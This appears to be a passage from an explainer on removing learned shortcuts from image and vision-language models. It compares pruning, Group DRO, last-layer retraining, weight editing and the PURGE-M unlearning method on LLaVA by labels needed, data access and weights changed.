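| Method | Labels | Trains on the original data? | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | cue in every training image | yes | all |
| Group DRO | class and background of every training image | yes | usually all |
| UnLearning from Experience | class, plus background in validation images to choose settings | yes | usually the last layer |
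| Last-layer retraining | class and background in a small separate set | no | last layer |
| Fast Model Debiasing, outside pairs | class and cue in each pair | no | last layer |
| Single-weight editing | examples of the cue | no | one |
| PURGE-M on LLaVA | object and cue in new training examples | no | adapters and connector |

Unlearning has a clear advantage over pruning and Group DRO when the original training data are missing or too large to process again. It also suits a model already in use, because developers often discover a shortcut only after release. They still need access to the weights, so Chen and colleagues note that their method can't be applied to a black-box model.

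But supervised fine-tuning and last-layer retraining have the same advantages. A developer can collect new photographs of empty lakes and train LLaVA to answer "no" without the model's original training data. Building the PURGE-M split would take the same 17 hours for either loss, and the PURGE paper doesn't report training times, so it's unclear whether unlearning is faster once the split is built.

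Unlearning has an advantage over retraining when a developer knows that an answer is wrong but doesn't have a right one. If a model describes an empty lake as "a boat on calm water", the developer can mark "boat" as an error and make it less likely without writing a better caption. This advantage doesn't apply to PURGE, which trains on yes/no questions, because ruling out "yes" leaves only "no".
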